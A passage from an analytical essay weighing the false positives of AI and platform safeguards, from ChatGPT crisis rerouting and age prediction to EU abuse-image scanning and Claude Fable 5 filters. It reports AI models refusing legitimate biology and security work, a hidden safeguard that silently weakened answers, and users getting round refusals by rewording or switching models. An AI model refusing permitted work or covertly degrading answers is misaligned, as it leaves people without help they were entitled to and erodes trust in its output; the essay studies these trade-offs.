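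The clinicians' lower percentages don't contradict the others, since GPT-4o may have given more or fewer unwanted answers than August's GPT-5. However, the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers, so what counts as an unwanted answer is partly a matter of opinion. All the figures measure how closely the model follows OpenAI's idea of a good answer, not how many people sought help or came to less harm.

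### Moving a message to another model

OpenAI also changes which model answers. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, whichever model the user had picked. Some users of GPT-4o reacted strongly when OpenAI began testing this in September 2025. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switches models for one message at a time and that ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks.

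By October, OpenAI was sending many of these messages to GPT-5 Instant instead, so that people got a helpful answer more quickly, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). The original rerouting had the side effect of making people wait longer when they were most upset. The change reduced that delay but kept the rerouting.

When the router makes a mistake, someone who was only describing a bad day gets one answer from a model they didn't choose, perhaps with a helpline number attached. This is less disruptive than a fallback on Fable 5, where the conversation can stay on the weaker model. But Fable users see a notice, while ChatGPT users have to suspect a switch and ask. OpenAI's October figures don't include how many messages it reroutes, how many of those came from people who weren't in distress, or how many people saw a crisis message they didn't need.

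A rough calculation suggests that the router could make many mistakes and still be worthwhile. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. If the router caught all of these and wrongly moved 1% of the rest, it would move about 20 harmless messages for each one it was meant to catch. Most people would accept 20 needless changes of model to get one suicidal person a better answer. They might not if the new model's answer were hardly any better, so the missing starting rate matters more here than the missing false-positive rate.

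In May 2026 OpenAI reported a rare check for side effects, having introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. In internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary use, though an average preference wouldn't reveal rare bad answers.

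### Guessing users' ages

OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the general topics the person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate can override a date of birth the user has given. It can also change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may be switched to the version for teenagers.

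That version limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. Users can still study, write and ask questions, so an adult mistaken for a minor loses little unless they want the limited content, as a crime novelist might.

To have the restrictions for minors lifted, an adult has to prove their age to Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only the person's age or date of birth. OpenAI doesn't run age prediction on people who have verified their age. An adult who is treated as a minor after an updated prediction can verify at any time, but the option isn't always available for other accounts. In November 2026, a fault in the mobile apps was showing the option to people who couldn't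 use it.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who minded the extra step less than having to hand over personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age. When OpenAI first announced its plans, it called them "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

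OpenAI's help page acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rates. The only public figure is that the system mistook children for adults about 12% of the time, according to Sherwood News, citing The Wall Street Journal. The figure emerged in a dispute over a planned "adult mode" that would have allowed more mature content. OpenAI's own council of mental-health experts unanimously opposed the feature, and OpenAI later delayed it. A 12% error rate does more harm if the adult version allows sexual content than if the two versions differ only slightly, so a developer can't decide whether an error rate is acceptable until it knows what the adult version will contain.

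There is no published rate for how often adults are mistaken for children. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) says that a similar system on YouTube wrongly flagged "countless" adults, which is too vague to calculate a rate from.

Even a low rate of mistaking adults for minors would affect many people. If 40 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were under 18 and half of them said so when they signed up, that half would get the protections automatically and the system would have to find the other 20 million. With a 12% miss rate, it would find 17.6 million and treat 2.4 million as adults. If it also misjudged 1% of the 760 million adults, it would move 7.6 million of them into the teenage version, and about 30% of the accounts it moved would belong to adults. If each of those adults spent five minutes proving their age, they would lose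 about 630,000 hours in total. At an error rate of 0.1%, 760,000 adults would lose about 63,000 hours.

OpenAI could publish a minimum count of these mistakes by counting the adults who verify their age after the system has moved them. The true number would be higher, because some adults won't bother to verify their age and others will refuse to send a picture of their face. Children mistaken for adults have no reason to report it, so complaints come almost entirely from adults. A company that responded only to complaints would gradually loosen the system and miss more children.

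Public information isn't enough to work out the balance. That would require knowing the error rate for adults, how many users are children, and how much harm the teenage version prevents for each child. The 12% figure is the share of children who miss out on the protections, and it doesn't measure how well the protections work.

### Scanning messages for images of abuse

Online platforms have used automatic detection for much longer than chatbots have, and European law has made some of them report their mistakes. The EU's privacy rules for electronic communications forbid companies to monitor messages without users' consent, but from 2021 a temporary exception allowed them to scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse. The exception lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted against extending it. In July, EU countries adopted a new one that lasts until 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily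 extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). The new exception doesn't cover apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, which encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them.

Negotiators were still working on permanent rules at the start of December. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), they hadn't settled whether companies may scan only for images already known to be illegal, or also for new images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. They also disagreed on whether scanning should be limited to specific targets and require a judge's approval.

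The choice between known and new images matters because the tools for finding them make mistakes at very different rates. To find a known image, software turns each picture into a short code and compares it with a list of codes for illegal pictures. Tests suggest that the most widely used tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, makes no more than one false match in 50 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). To find a new image, a classifier has to judge what the picture shows.

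The Commission says a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, can reach "a 99% precision rate", and takes this to mean a 0.1% false-positive rate. But precision is the share of flags that are correct, not the share of legal pictures that are wrongly flagged. Both figures can be right only if at least about 9% of the test pictures were illegal.

On a real service, the share is far lower. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as illegal, or 2.7 in a million. A classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 1,000 items in each million, or about 370 for every illegal one. Across Microsoft's traffic, that would be 9.6 million wrong flags a year, and someone would have to look at millions of private pictures to sort them out. Microsoft's count leaves out illegal pictures that its tools missed, but even if the true number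 were ten times higher, there would be about 37 wrong flags for each correct one.

Matching against a list doesn't have this problem. If the rate of one false match in 50 billion is per item scanned, Microsoft should expect about one false match every five years. But it reported reversing its decisions on 34 items. Some of these reversals could be due to reviewers' mistakes or to harmless pictures that ended up on the list, neither of which is included in the matching software's error rate.

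### Five companies, four ways of counting errors

Five companies sent the Commission reports on their scanning in 2023 and 2024. Google divided the number of flagged items that its reviewers didn't confirm by the total number its matching software flagged, and got an error rate of 0.54% in 2024 (ten out of 1,834). Yubo, a social app, used a similar method for its grooming detector and got 13%, down from 20% a year earlier. Meta divided the number of items it restored after appeals by the number it had acted on, and got 0.12%. LinkedIn divided the number of accounts it restored by the number of appeals, and reported 0%, although both numbers were zero. Microsoft said it didn't have enough data to calculate a rate.

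Meta's method counts every decision nobody appealed as correct. In 2024 users appealed about 76,900 of 1.5 million decisions, and Meta reversed about 1,800, or 2.3% of those appealed. If the unappealed decisions were wrong just as often, Meta would have made about 35,000 mistakes in total. The true number is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. However, some innocent people give up, and Meta may have rejected some valid appeals.

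Google's error rate changes when it is calculated per account instead of per item. Google reported 503 accounts in 2024 for sending at least one illegal item, and reinstated 19 after appeals. If those 19 were among the 503, nearly 4% of the reported accounts were later reinstated, about seven times the error rate for items. The Commission noted that companies hadn't explained why they reinstated accounts, so some of the 19 may have been reinstated for reasons other than a mistaken match.

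### From a flag to the police

Companies pass what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that forwards tips to police around the world. Germany's federal police received 205,728 of these tips in 2024. They considered 106,353 relevant under German criminal law and the other 48% irrelevant, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that about half were still irrelevant in June 2026, when more than 500 tips were arriving a day.

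The 48% and Google's 0.54% can both be accurate, because Google's reviewers check whether a picture breaks the company's rules, while the police check whether someone may have broken German law. The tips also come from social networks and other services as well as from private messages. Many of the irrelevant tips, which Meister calls false reports, may describe real pictures that are not criminal in Germany. The distinction may matter little to the people concerned, since police staff review the tips either way. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament, objects that this intrudes on the intimate privacy of minors in particular.

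Mistakes can also happen after the tip arrives. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the federal police accused a hosting company of spreading illegal images. The accusation was based on two legal YouTube videos, which nobody seems to have watched first. The police admitted the error only after a journalist asked.

The benefits of scanning are harder to count than the tips. Austria, one of the few countries to count the children it identified specifically through NCMEC's tips, identified six in 2024 from about 18,000 tips. Germany listed 19,344 child victims that year, but its figure includes cases unrelated to scanning or even to the internet. Taking an image out of circulation also helps the child in it, even if the police never find them.

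The lapse in the spring of 2026 does not show how much scanning adds, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would carry on scanning on other legal grounds. The German police had warned of a drastic fall in tips, but they still received more than 10,000 a month and found no clear effect. Meister concludes that the law was unnecessary, but with scanning set to continue, tips would have kept coming even if it produced nearly all of them. Encryption has had a clearer effect. EU-related tips from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024, which NCMEC attributes partly to services that encrypted their messages and stopped scanning them.

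### The cost of being scanned

The figures for known images come closest here to letting us weigh benefit against harm. Even if all 34 of Microsoft's reversals fell in 2024, it identified about 760 illegal items for each known mistake. At that rate, scanning would be worthwhile unless one wrong flag did more than 760 times as much harm as leaving one illegal image in circulation. Unknown mistakes would lower that number, but they would have to be very common to change the conclusion.

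But this leaves out k, the harm a safeguard does each time it checks an item. Microsoft scanned about 370,000 items for each illegal one it found. If an automated check of a holiday photo does its owner no harm, k is zero and the case for matching known images is strong. Many opponents of scanning think the check is itself an intrusion, even when it finds nothing. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Better software can't answer the objection about intrusion, because it applies even to the 370,000 items that the software correctly leaves alone. The dispute over whether such small intrusions add up to something serious is the same as the one over lost minutes.

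The Commission didn't try to calculate whether the benefits justified the interference with users' rights. It found the data "insufficient" to decide, but added that there was no indication that the benefits fell short. Breyer, a long-standing campaigner against the law, objects in *Chat control evaluation report* to making the exception permanent on that basis. The objection is partly fair, because data this patchy would be unlikely to show that the interference outweighed the benefits even if it did, but they would be just as unlikely to show that the benefits were greater.

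### One false positive, from seconds to months

The error rates that companies report for their flags range from 0.12% to 13%, roughly a hundredfold difference, but the harm from a single mistake varies far more. The losses in this table are invented, but their order is hard to dispute. The last column applies the threshold rule from decision curve analysis, c / (H + c), where c is the loss from a false flag and H is the benefit of acting on a true case, assumed to be 1,000 hours throughout.

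| Mistake | Assumed loss to the person | Number that equal one wrongful investigation | Act if the chance of a true case is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless crisis message | 30 seconds | 24,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Adult asked to prove their age | 5 minutes | 2,400 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Account wrongly suspended | 20 hours | 10 | 1 in 51 |
| Wrongful police investigation | 200 hours | 1 | 1 in 6 |

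On these assumptions, a million needless crisis messages take up about as much time as 42 wrongful investigations. A chatbot company can therefore reasonably offer a helpline number to people who are almost certainly fine, but a platform that reported people to the police on equally weak evidence would do enormous damage. Counting only hours also understates the harm of the more serious mistakes. Someone the police suspect of child abuse may lose friends or a job, and may not get them back even after being cleared.

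A company can also reduce the harm each mistake does. Halving the harm from each wrong flag reduces the total by as much as halving the number of wrong flags. OpenAI did something like this when it moved distressed users to a faster model, and it could do the same for adults it mistakes for minors by accepting proof of age that doesn't involve a face or a passport. For illegal images, the easiest protection is to have a person look at the picture before anyone calls the police. Google told the Commission that in 2023 its staff reviewed every suspected new image before reporting it. In the German hosting case, watching the videos for a few minutes would have been enough to catch the mistake.

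## Who bears the side effects

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards could weaken answers without telling the user if a request concerned the development of frontier language models, such as the design of chips for training them. The system could alter the request, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations".

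### How concentrated 0.03% can be

If the 0.03% of requests affected were spread evenly, every organisation would get about three weakened answers in 10,000. If they all came from 0.1% of organisations, each sending an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken 30% of those organisations' answers (0.03/0.1). Anthropic wrote "fewer than 0.1%", so under these assumptions the share would be at least 30%. If only 0.05% of organisations were affected, it would be 60%.

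Companies that build AI models probably use Claude more than most customers do, which lowers the share.

| Traffic per affected organisation | Share of its answers weakened | Multiple of the overall 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 30% | 1,000 |
| 3 times the average | 10% | 333 |
| 10 times the average | 3% | 100 |
| 100 times the average | 0.3% | 10 |

"Concentrated" may also mean that most, but not all, of the affected requests came from these organisations. If they accounted for 80%, every share in the table would fall by a fifth. But even for an organisation that sent 100 times the average number of requests, the share of answers weakened would still be about ten times the overall figure.

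Anthropic meant to slow down companies that were building rival frontier models, so weakened answers to those companies weren't side effects. The side effects fell on people the safeguard flagged by mistake, and Anthropic didn't estimate how many there were. The company expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the effect on frontier model development, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared the safeguard would also affect people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

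### Secrecy as a cost to everyone

AI researchers began objecting within hours of the release. The next day, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible, and by 11 June it had revised the system card. Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

Anthropic had hidden the safeguard so it could target requests more narrowly and flag fewer people by mistake. After the reversal, it warned that users might see more false positives. The change therefore probably increased the number of people affected, but they would at least know what had happened.

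Critics thought the secrecy itself did harm. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who develops open AI models, accused Anthropic of misleading its users. Lambert didn't object in the same way to the cybersecurity and biology filters, which were frustrating but visible to users when they acted. Because the other safeguard was hidden, Lambert could no longer trust the model for professional work on AI, whether or not the safeguard had ever weakened an answer. Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed but not when it acted, so any disappointing answer about machine learning could look like sabotage.

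This kind of doubt can do more harm than the weakened answers do. Suppose the safeguard weakens three answers in 10,000, and users spend an extra minute checking 5% of all answers because they no longer trust them. For every 10,000 answers, the checking takes 500 minutes, so the weakened answers would do more harm only if each one wasted nearly three hours of a user's time. A rate of 5% is probably too high, since someone who wants a recipe has no reason to suspect sabotage. At 0.5%, the checking would take 50 minutes, and the threshold would fall to about 17 minutes per weakened answer. A false-positive rate doesn't count the time spent checking, because users spend it on answers that the safeguard never touched.

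### Biologists and clinicians

Fable 5's visible filters also affected some professions far more than others. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) measured how 19 models handled biological research requests in May 2026, shortly before Fable 5 came out. It used 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 sets of three that differ only in the target. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin that the US government lists as a dangerous agent. The researchers sent every prompt to each model five times and had three other language models classify the answers.

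Given identical prompts, models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the time. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with others, although the plausible range is about 6 to 78 because the test included few models. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% fell under the same safety-policy reason. Weidener and colleagues think this points to a filter around the models rather than the models' own judgment of each case. A biologist's chance of a refusal can therefore depend heavily on which company's model their laboratory uses.

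Working biologists would see different rates from these, because the researchers deliberately chose dangerous or potentially dangerous organisms for two thirds of the prompts. The comparison within each set is more informative. Weidener and colleagues summarise it with Youden's J, the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 served biologists worse than earlier versions did, because its J was 65% lower and it was no better at detecting risky prompts.

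However, every refusal of a risky prompt counts as a success in J. Someone who wants a protein that binds to a toxin may well be working on an antidote, so a model with a high J could be refusing many people who mean no harm.

The risk level in this test depends on the organism, so people who study the most dangerous diseases are at a disadvantage whatever their purpose. In *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, a researcher in Nigeria describes answering a government call for vaccines against Lassa fever after it resurged there. Lassa virus requires the highest level of laboratory containment, so it would fall into the riskiest of Weidener and colleagues' three groups. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the work as sensitive and limited their help, and the researcher finished designing the vaccine components with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The researcher argues that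 safeguards may most hinder scientists in poorer countries who work on local diseases.

There is less evidence about clinicians. The exam-question test at Fable 5's launch included only 15 questions on medicine, and Anthropic gave no separate figure for health professionals when it loosened the biology filter in August. Family doctors probably gained far more from that change than virologists did.

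### Security staff

Defenders of computer networks have to discuss attacks in much the same words as attackers do. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending live systems against professional attackers in a US competition. All the prompts had a legitimate purpose, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 6.6%.

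| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The overall rate of 12.2% would mean little to a student who spent the competition analysing malicious software, or to one who only read logs.

Students who mentioned that they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). The models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely. Campbell and colleagues also report a refusal rate of 50% for prompts that combined a claim of permission with words such as "exploit" or "payload". But the published rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts, so the 50% figure is very uncertain.

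The researchers counted refusals with a program that searched for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, the program flagged 50% as refusals, but a check by hand found only 35%. This doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that their rates are upper bounds, because the program flagged only 12% of all answers, so the sample can't have been typical. If half the sample came from flagged answers and half from the rest, the published agreement figures imply that the program wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed five refusals. Unflagged answers are so much more common overall that the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out, leaving a true rate of about 12%.

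A bigger limitation is that the models date from 2024. Companies have since rewritten their cybersecurity filters several times, so the differences between tasks are more likely to hold today than the rates themselves.

### Dialect, identity and illness

A filter can also react to how someone writes. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work in which systems for detecting harmful content disproportionately flagged text that resembled African American English, even when the writer didn't mention race. A related problem appears in reward models, which score answers during training and so shape what a chatbot learns. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that they matched human preferences about four percentage points less often on African American Language than on White Mainstream English.

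Neither result measures how often a chatbot refuses requests. A reward model that misjudges a dialect could make a chatbot refuse that dialect's speakers more often, or just give them worse answers. The same uncertainty applies to speakers of languages with few examples in a filter's training data.

People who write about their own identity or illness have a similar problem to security staff. Someone describing past self-harm uses many of the same words as someone in immediate danger, and a person quoting an insult they received repeats the insult. This overlap is a reason to expect more false positives for these writers, but it doesn't show how many more.

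Developers could measure these differences without recording anyone's race or health. They could write the same harmless request in several dialects, or with and without a mention of the writer's illness, and compare refusal rates. Weidener and colleagues use this method in their sets of three, which differ only in the target protein.

### What complaints can show

A complaint can reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they were building. Claude Code found one that could be fixed by changing a single line, and then a safeguard stopped the work. A test that scored each request separately could miss the frustration of learning about a weakness and then getting no help in fixing it.

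The details of a complaint still need checking. Anthropic's rules let ordinary users find and fix flaws in their own source code, so the block was probably a mistake by the classifier. But techtipsy also wanted to know whether attackers could adapt published exploits to use against the product, which is closer to work that Anthropic restricts on purpose. The post also complains that people who apply for an exemption lose any right to have their data deleted immediately. That is the general rule, but organisations that already have an immediate deletion arrangement for Anthropic's most capable models can keep it for internal work.

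Complaints can't show how common a failure is. A thousand complaints could come from 10,000 wrong refusals if one affected person in ten complains, or from a million if one in 1,000 does. Engineers with blogs are probably more likely to complain in public than patients are. Hidden safeguards make complaints an even less reliable measure, since people whose answers Fable 5 secretly weakened had no way to know it, while many people who were never affected were furious.

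Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its filters. This is an easy way to find errors, but the filters will improve fastest for people who report errors and may change little for those who give up without reporting them.

A survey of randomly chosen users would avoid much of this bias. If 5% of users had been wrongly refused in the past month, a survey of 2,000 people could estimate that share to within about one percentage point. But if one user in 1,000 is a biologist, the survey would include only about two biologists, so a company would need to survey the most affected professions separately. Respondents also can't report an intervention they never noticed, and some will call a justified refusal a mistake.

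### Exemptions for vetted users

The main remedy for concentrated side effects is to loosen filters for people who can show they need it. This is also consistent with rules that put the worst-affected people first. If vetted professionals account for 40% of a filter's false positives but only 1% of the dangerous requests it stops, exempting them removes 40% of the false positives and gives up 1% of the benefit.

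Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security work, as they stood in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
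| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer | None |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |

Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, the company that checks ages for OpenAI, collects and holds the images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Organisations must give their registration details and meet security requirements that get stricter at each level. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval. Even approved users may sometimes be blocked wrongly.

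OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in it and then applying to Anthropic's.

Biologists had to wait longer. Anthropic promised a programme for them when it launched Fable 5 in June. Eleven weeks later, on 27 August, the first participants had only just enrolled, and other biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). The same announcement offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions, but these don't remove the filters.

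These programmes leave some people out. Users on Anthropic's free plan can't apply for the cybersecurity programme, and independent researchers can get only the lowest level. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company may also turn down organisations whose identity it can't confirm, or whose government might force them to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Each exclusion has a plausible security reason, because an attacker could use an exemption they obtained or stole. But the excluded groups also contain many harmless people, who continue to bear the full side effects.

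Applying for an exemption also takes time. If an application takes two hours and each wrong refusal wastes ten minutes, applying is worthwhile only for someone who expects to avoid more than 12 refusals. A penetration tester might reach that number in a week, while a hobbyist who meets three a year would need more than four years. As the most affected people get exemptions, the remaining side effects are increasingly spread among occasional users and concentrated among professionals who can't get an exemption. Developers may hear less about those professionals once larger organisations stop complaining.

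### When users reword or leave

Someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or take it to another model. Either option reduces the harm from a false positive, but it also reduces the safeguard's benefit if an attacker uses it.

Campbell and colleagues tested rewording by removing the claims of permission from refused prompts while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate for this group of prompts fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so more than a third of the refused requests got an answer. Some of the fall may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second try, and the researchers don't report resending the prompts unchanged. If the effect is real, honest users who want an answer will learn not to explain their purpose, which will make their requests harder for the filter to distinguish from those of attackers who hide theirs. An automated defensive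 program may not be able to reword a request, so a refusal could leave a system exposed.

Other users switch to a different model. Techtipsy, for example, used GLM 5.3, an open model that a European company can run on its own terms, to confirm the flaw, fix it and check the repair. Techtipsy argues that criminals also switch models, so the safeguards stop only honest users. Campbell and colleagues similarly argue that attackers can choose any tool, while defenders often have to use the ones their employer allows.

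How switching to another model affects the overall balance depends on whether attackers or ordinary users do it more often. In the earlier example, a filter blocked about 526 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stopped. Suppose that people who switch recover 80% of what they wanted. If half the attackers and half the ordinary users switch, the filter's benefit and the harm from wrong refusals both fall by 40%, and the break-even ratio stays at 526. If 80% of attackers but only 20% of ordinary users switch, the benefit falls by 64%, the harm falls by 16%, and the ratio rises to about 1,230. An attack would then have to be more than twice as bad as before, relative to a wrong refusal, to justify the filter. An attacker who switches also escapes the first company's account monitoring.

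The Lassa researcher asks what a safeguard has achieved if another model answers the same question. If DeepSeek's help was as good as the help ChatGPT and Claude withheld, their safeguards slowed the researcher down a little and prevented nothing. But the researcher was designing a vaccine, so the case doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have been as useful to someone trying to make a weapon.

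## Evidence on the harm that safeguards prevent

Developers can count a safeguard's wrong refusals, fallbacks and delays, but not the attacks it prevents. They have to estimate this targeted benefit from laboratory trials, investigations of misuse, tests of rival models and expert judgment.

### From a blocked request to a prevented harm

A safeguard can reduce the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get through, by much more than it reduces harm. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to carry out some kind of attack. On average, one would succeed without any AI model, 1.5 with an unguarded model, and 1.1 with a guarded one. Even if the guarded model's filter blocks 95% of the attackers' requests, it prevents only 0.4 attacks a year, a fall of 27%. Most of the attackers would have failed anyway, one would have succeeded without help, and some will rephrase their questions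 or use another tool.

The benefit therefore depends on how many people try, how likely they are to succeed without the model, how much the model adds, how often that extra ability leads to an attack, how bad the attack is, and how many people would simply switch to another tool. In symbols:

Harm prevented per year = A × (p₁ − p₂) × D

Suppose attackers make A serious attempts a year, and a successful attempt does D in damage on average. An attempt succeeds with probability p₁ if the attacker can use the unguarded model, and p₂ if the attacker faces the safeguard but can use any other tool. The safeguard then prevents an expected A × (p₁ − p₂) × D in damage a year, which is the benefit side of the net-effect formula, counted by attempt instead of by request. If p₀ is the probability of success with no AI at all, a filter can prevent at most A × (p₁ − p₀) × D.

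Attack success rates can also make a filter look weaker than it is. If a project needs 20 separate answers and a filter stops only 30% of dangerous requests, an attacker with one try at each has a 0.7²⁰ chance, or about 0.08%, of getting all 20. But an attacker who can rephrase has many tries, and one with a universal jailbreak can get every answer the same way.

### How many people try

Criminals and spies use AI models for hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it, and targeted more than 20 organisations. In another case, extortionists broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

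These cases show that the danger is real, but not how much of it safeguards prevent. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so we can't calculate a rate from them, and they leave out attackers it failed to notice. The company found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have the strictest cybersecurity filters. The filters may be the reason, but Fable had been public for less than three months by the end of August, and attackers could use Anthropic's other models instead.

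In biology, it is hard to say what counts as an attempt at misuse. Anthropic describes five cases of working scientists whose research could serve either medicine or weapons, and doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. Any requests that a filter blocked were false positives unless the research was secretly part of a weapons programme. A 30-day search for activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

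A mistake at Anthropic provides rare evidence of what people do when there is no filter. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the biology filters for contractors giving feedback on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which covers the risk report Anthropic published in August. About 50,000 people had access, and their exchanges with the models numbered about 133 million. Anthropic later used a model to search all the messages they sent, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

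This suggests that few people try, but it can't show that the number is negligible. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 50,000 people is compatible with a true rate of up to six in 100,000, which would be 60,000 people in a service with a billion users. The contractors also weren't typical users. Companies had hired them for particular tasks, and most presumably didn't know that the filters were off. Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have got hired at one of those companies.

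After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that two of the company's four risk ratings rose, neither above "low". Unless such a rating comes with a probability, a developer can't use it to work out how many wrong refusals the danger would justify.

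### What a model adds

The best public evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. All participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a type of virus not known to cause disease.

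The trial mainly measured how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If six or seven novices in 100 would finish using only the internet, the models could have reduced that to about two or raised it to about 17.

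The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they typically finished about six days sooner. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences.

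The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the help that a filter could remove. If the trial's ratio of 1.4 applied to a whole attack, a perfect filter would prevent only about 29% of novices' successes (0.4/1.4). If the models gave novices no real help, it would prevent none of them.

None of this evidence gives an estimate for the models of late 2026. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, which is one reason it rates the model as more dangerous. The company worries mainly about sophisticated attackers, whom the trial didn't include. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They suggest that experts may benefit more than novices because experts ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

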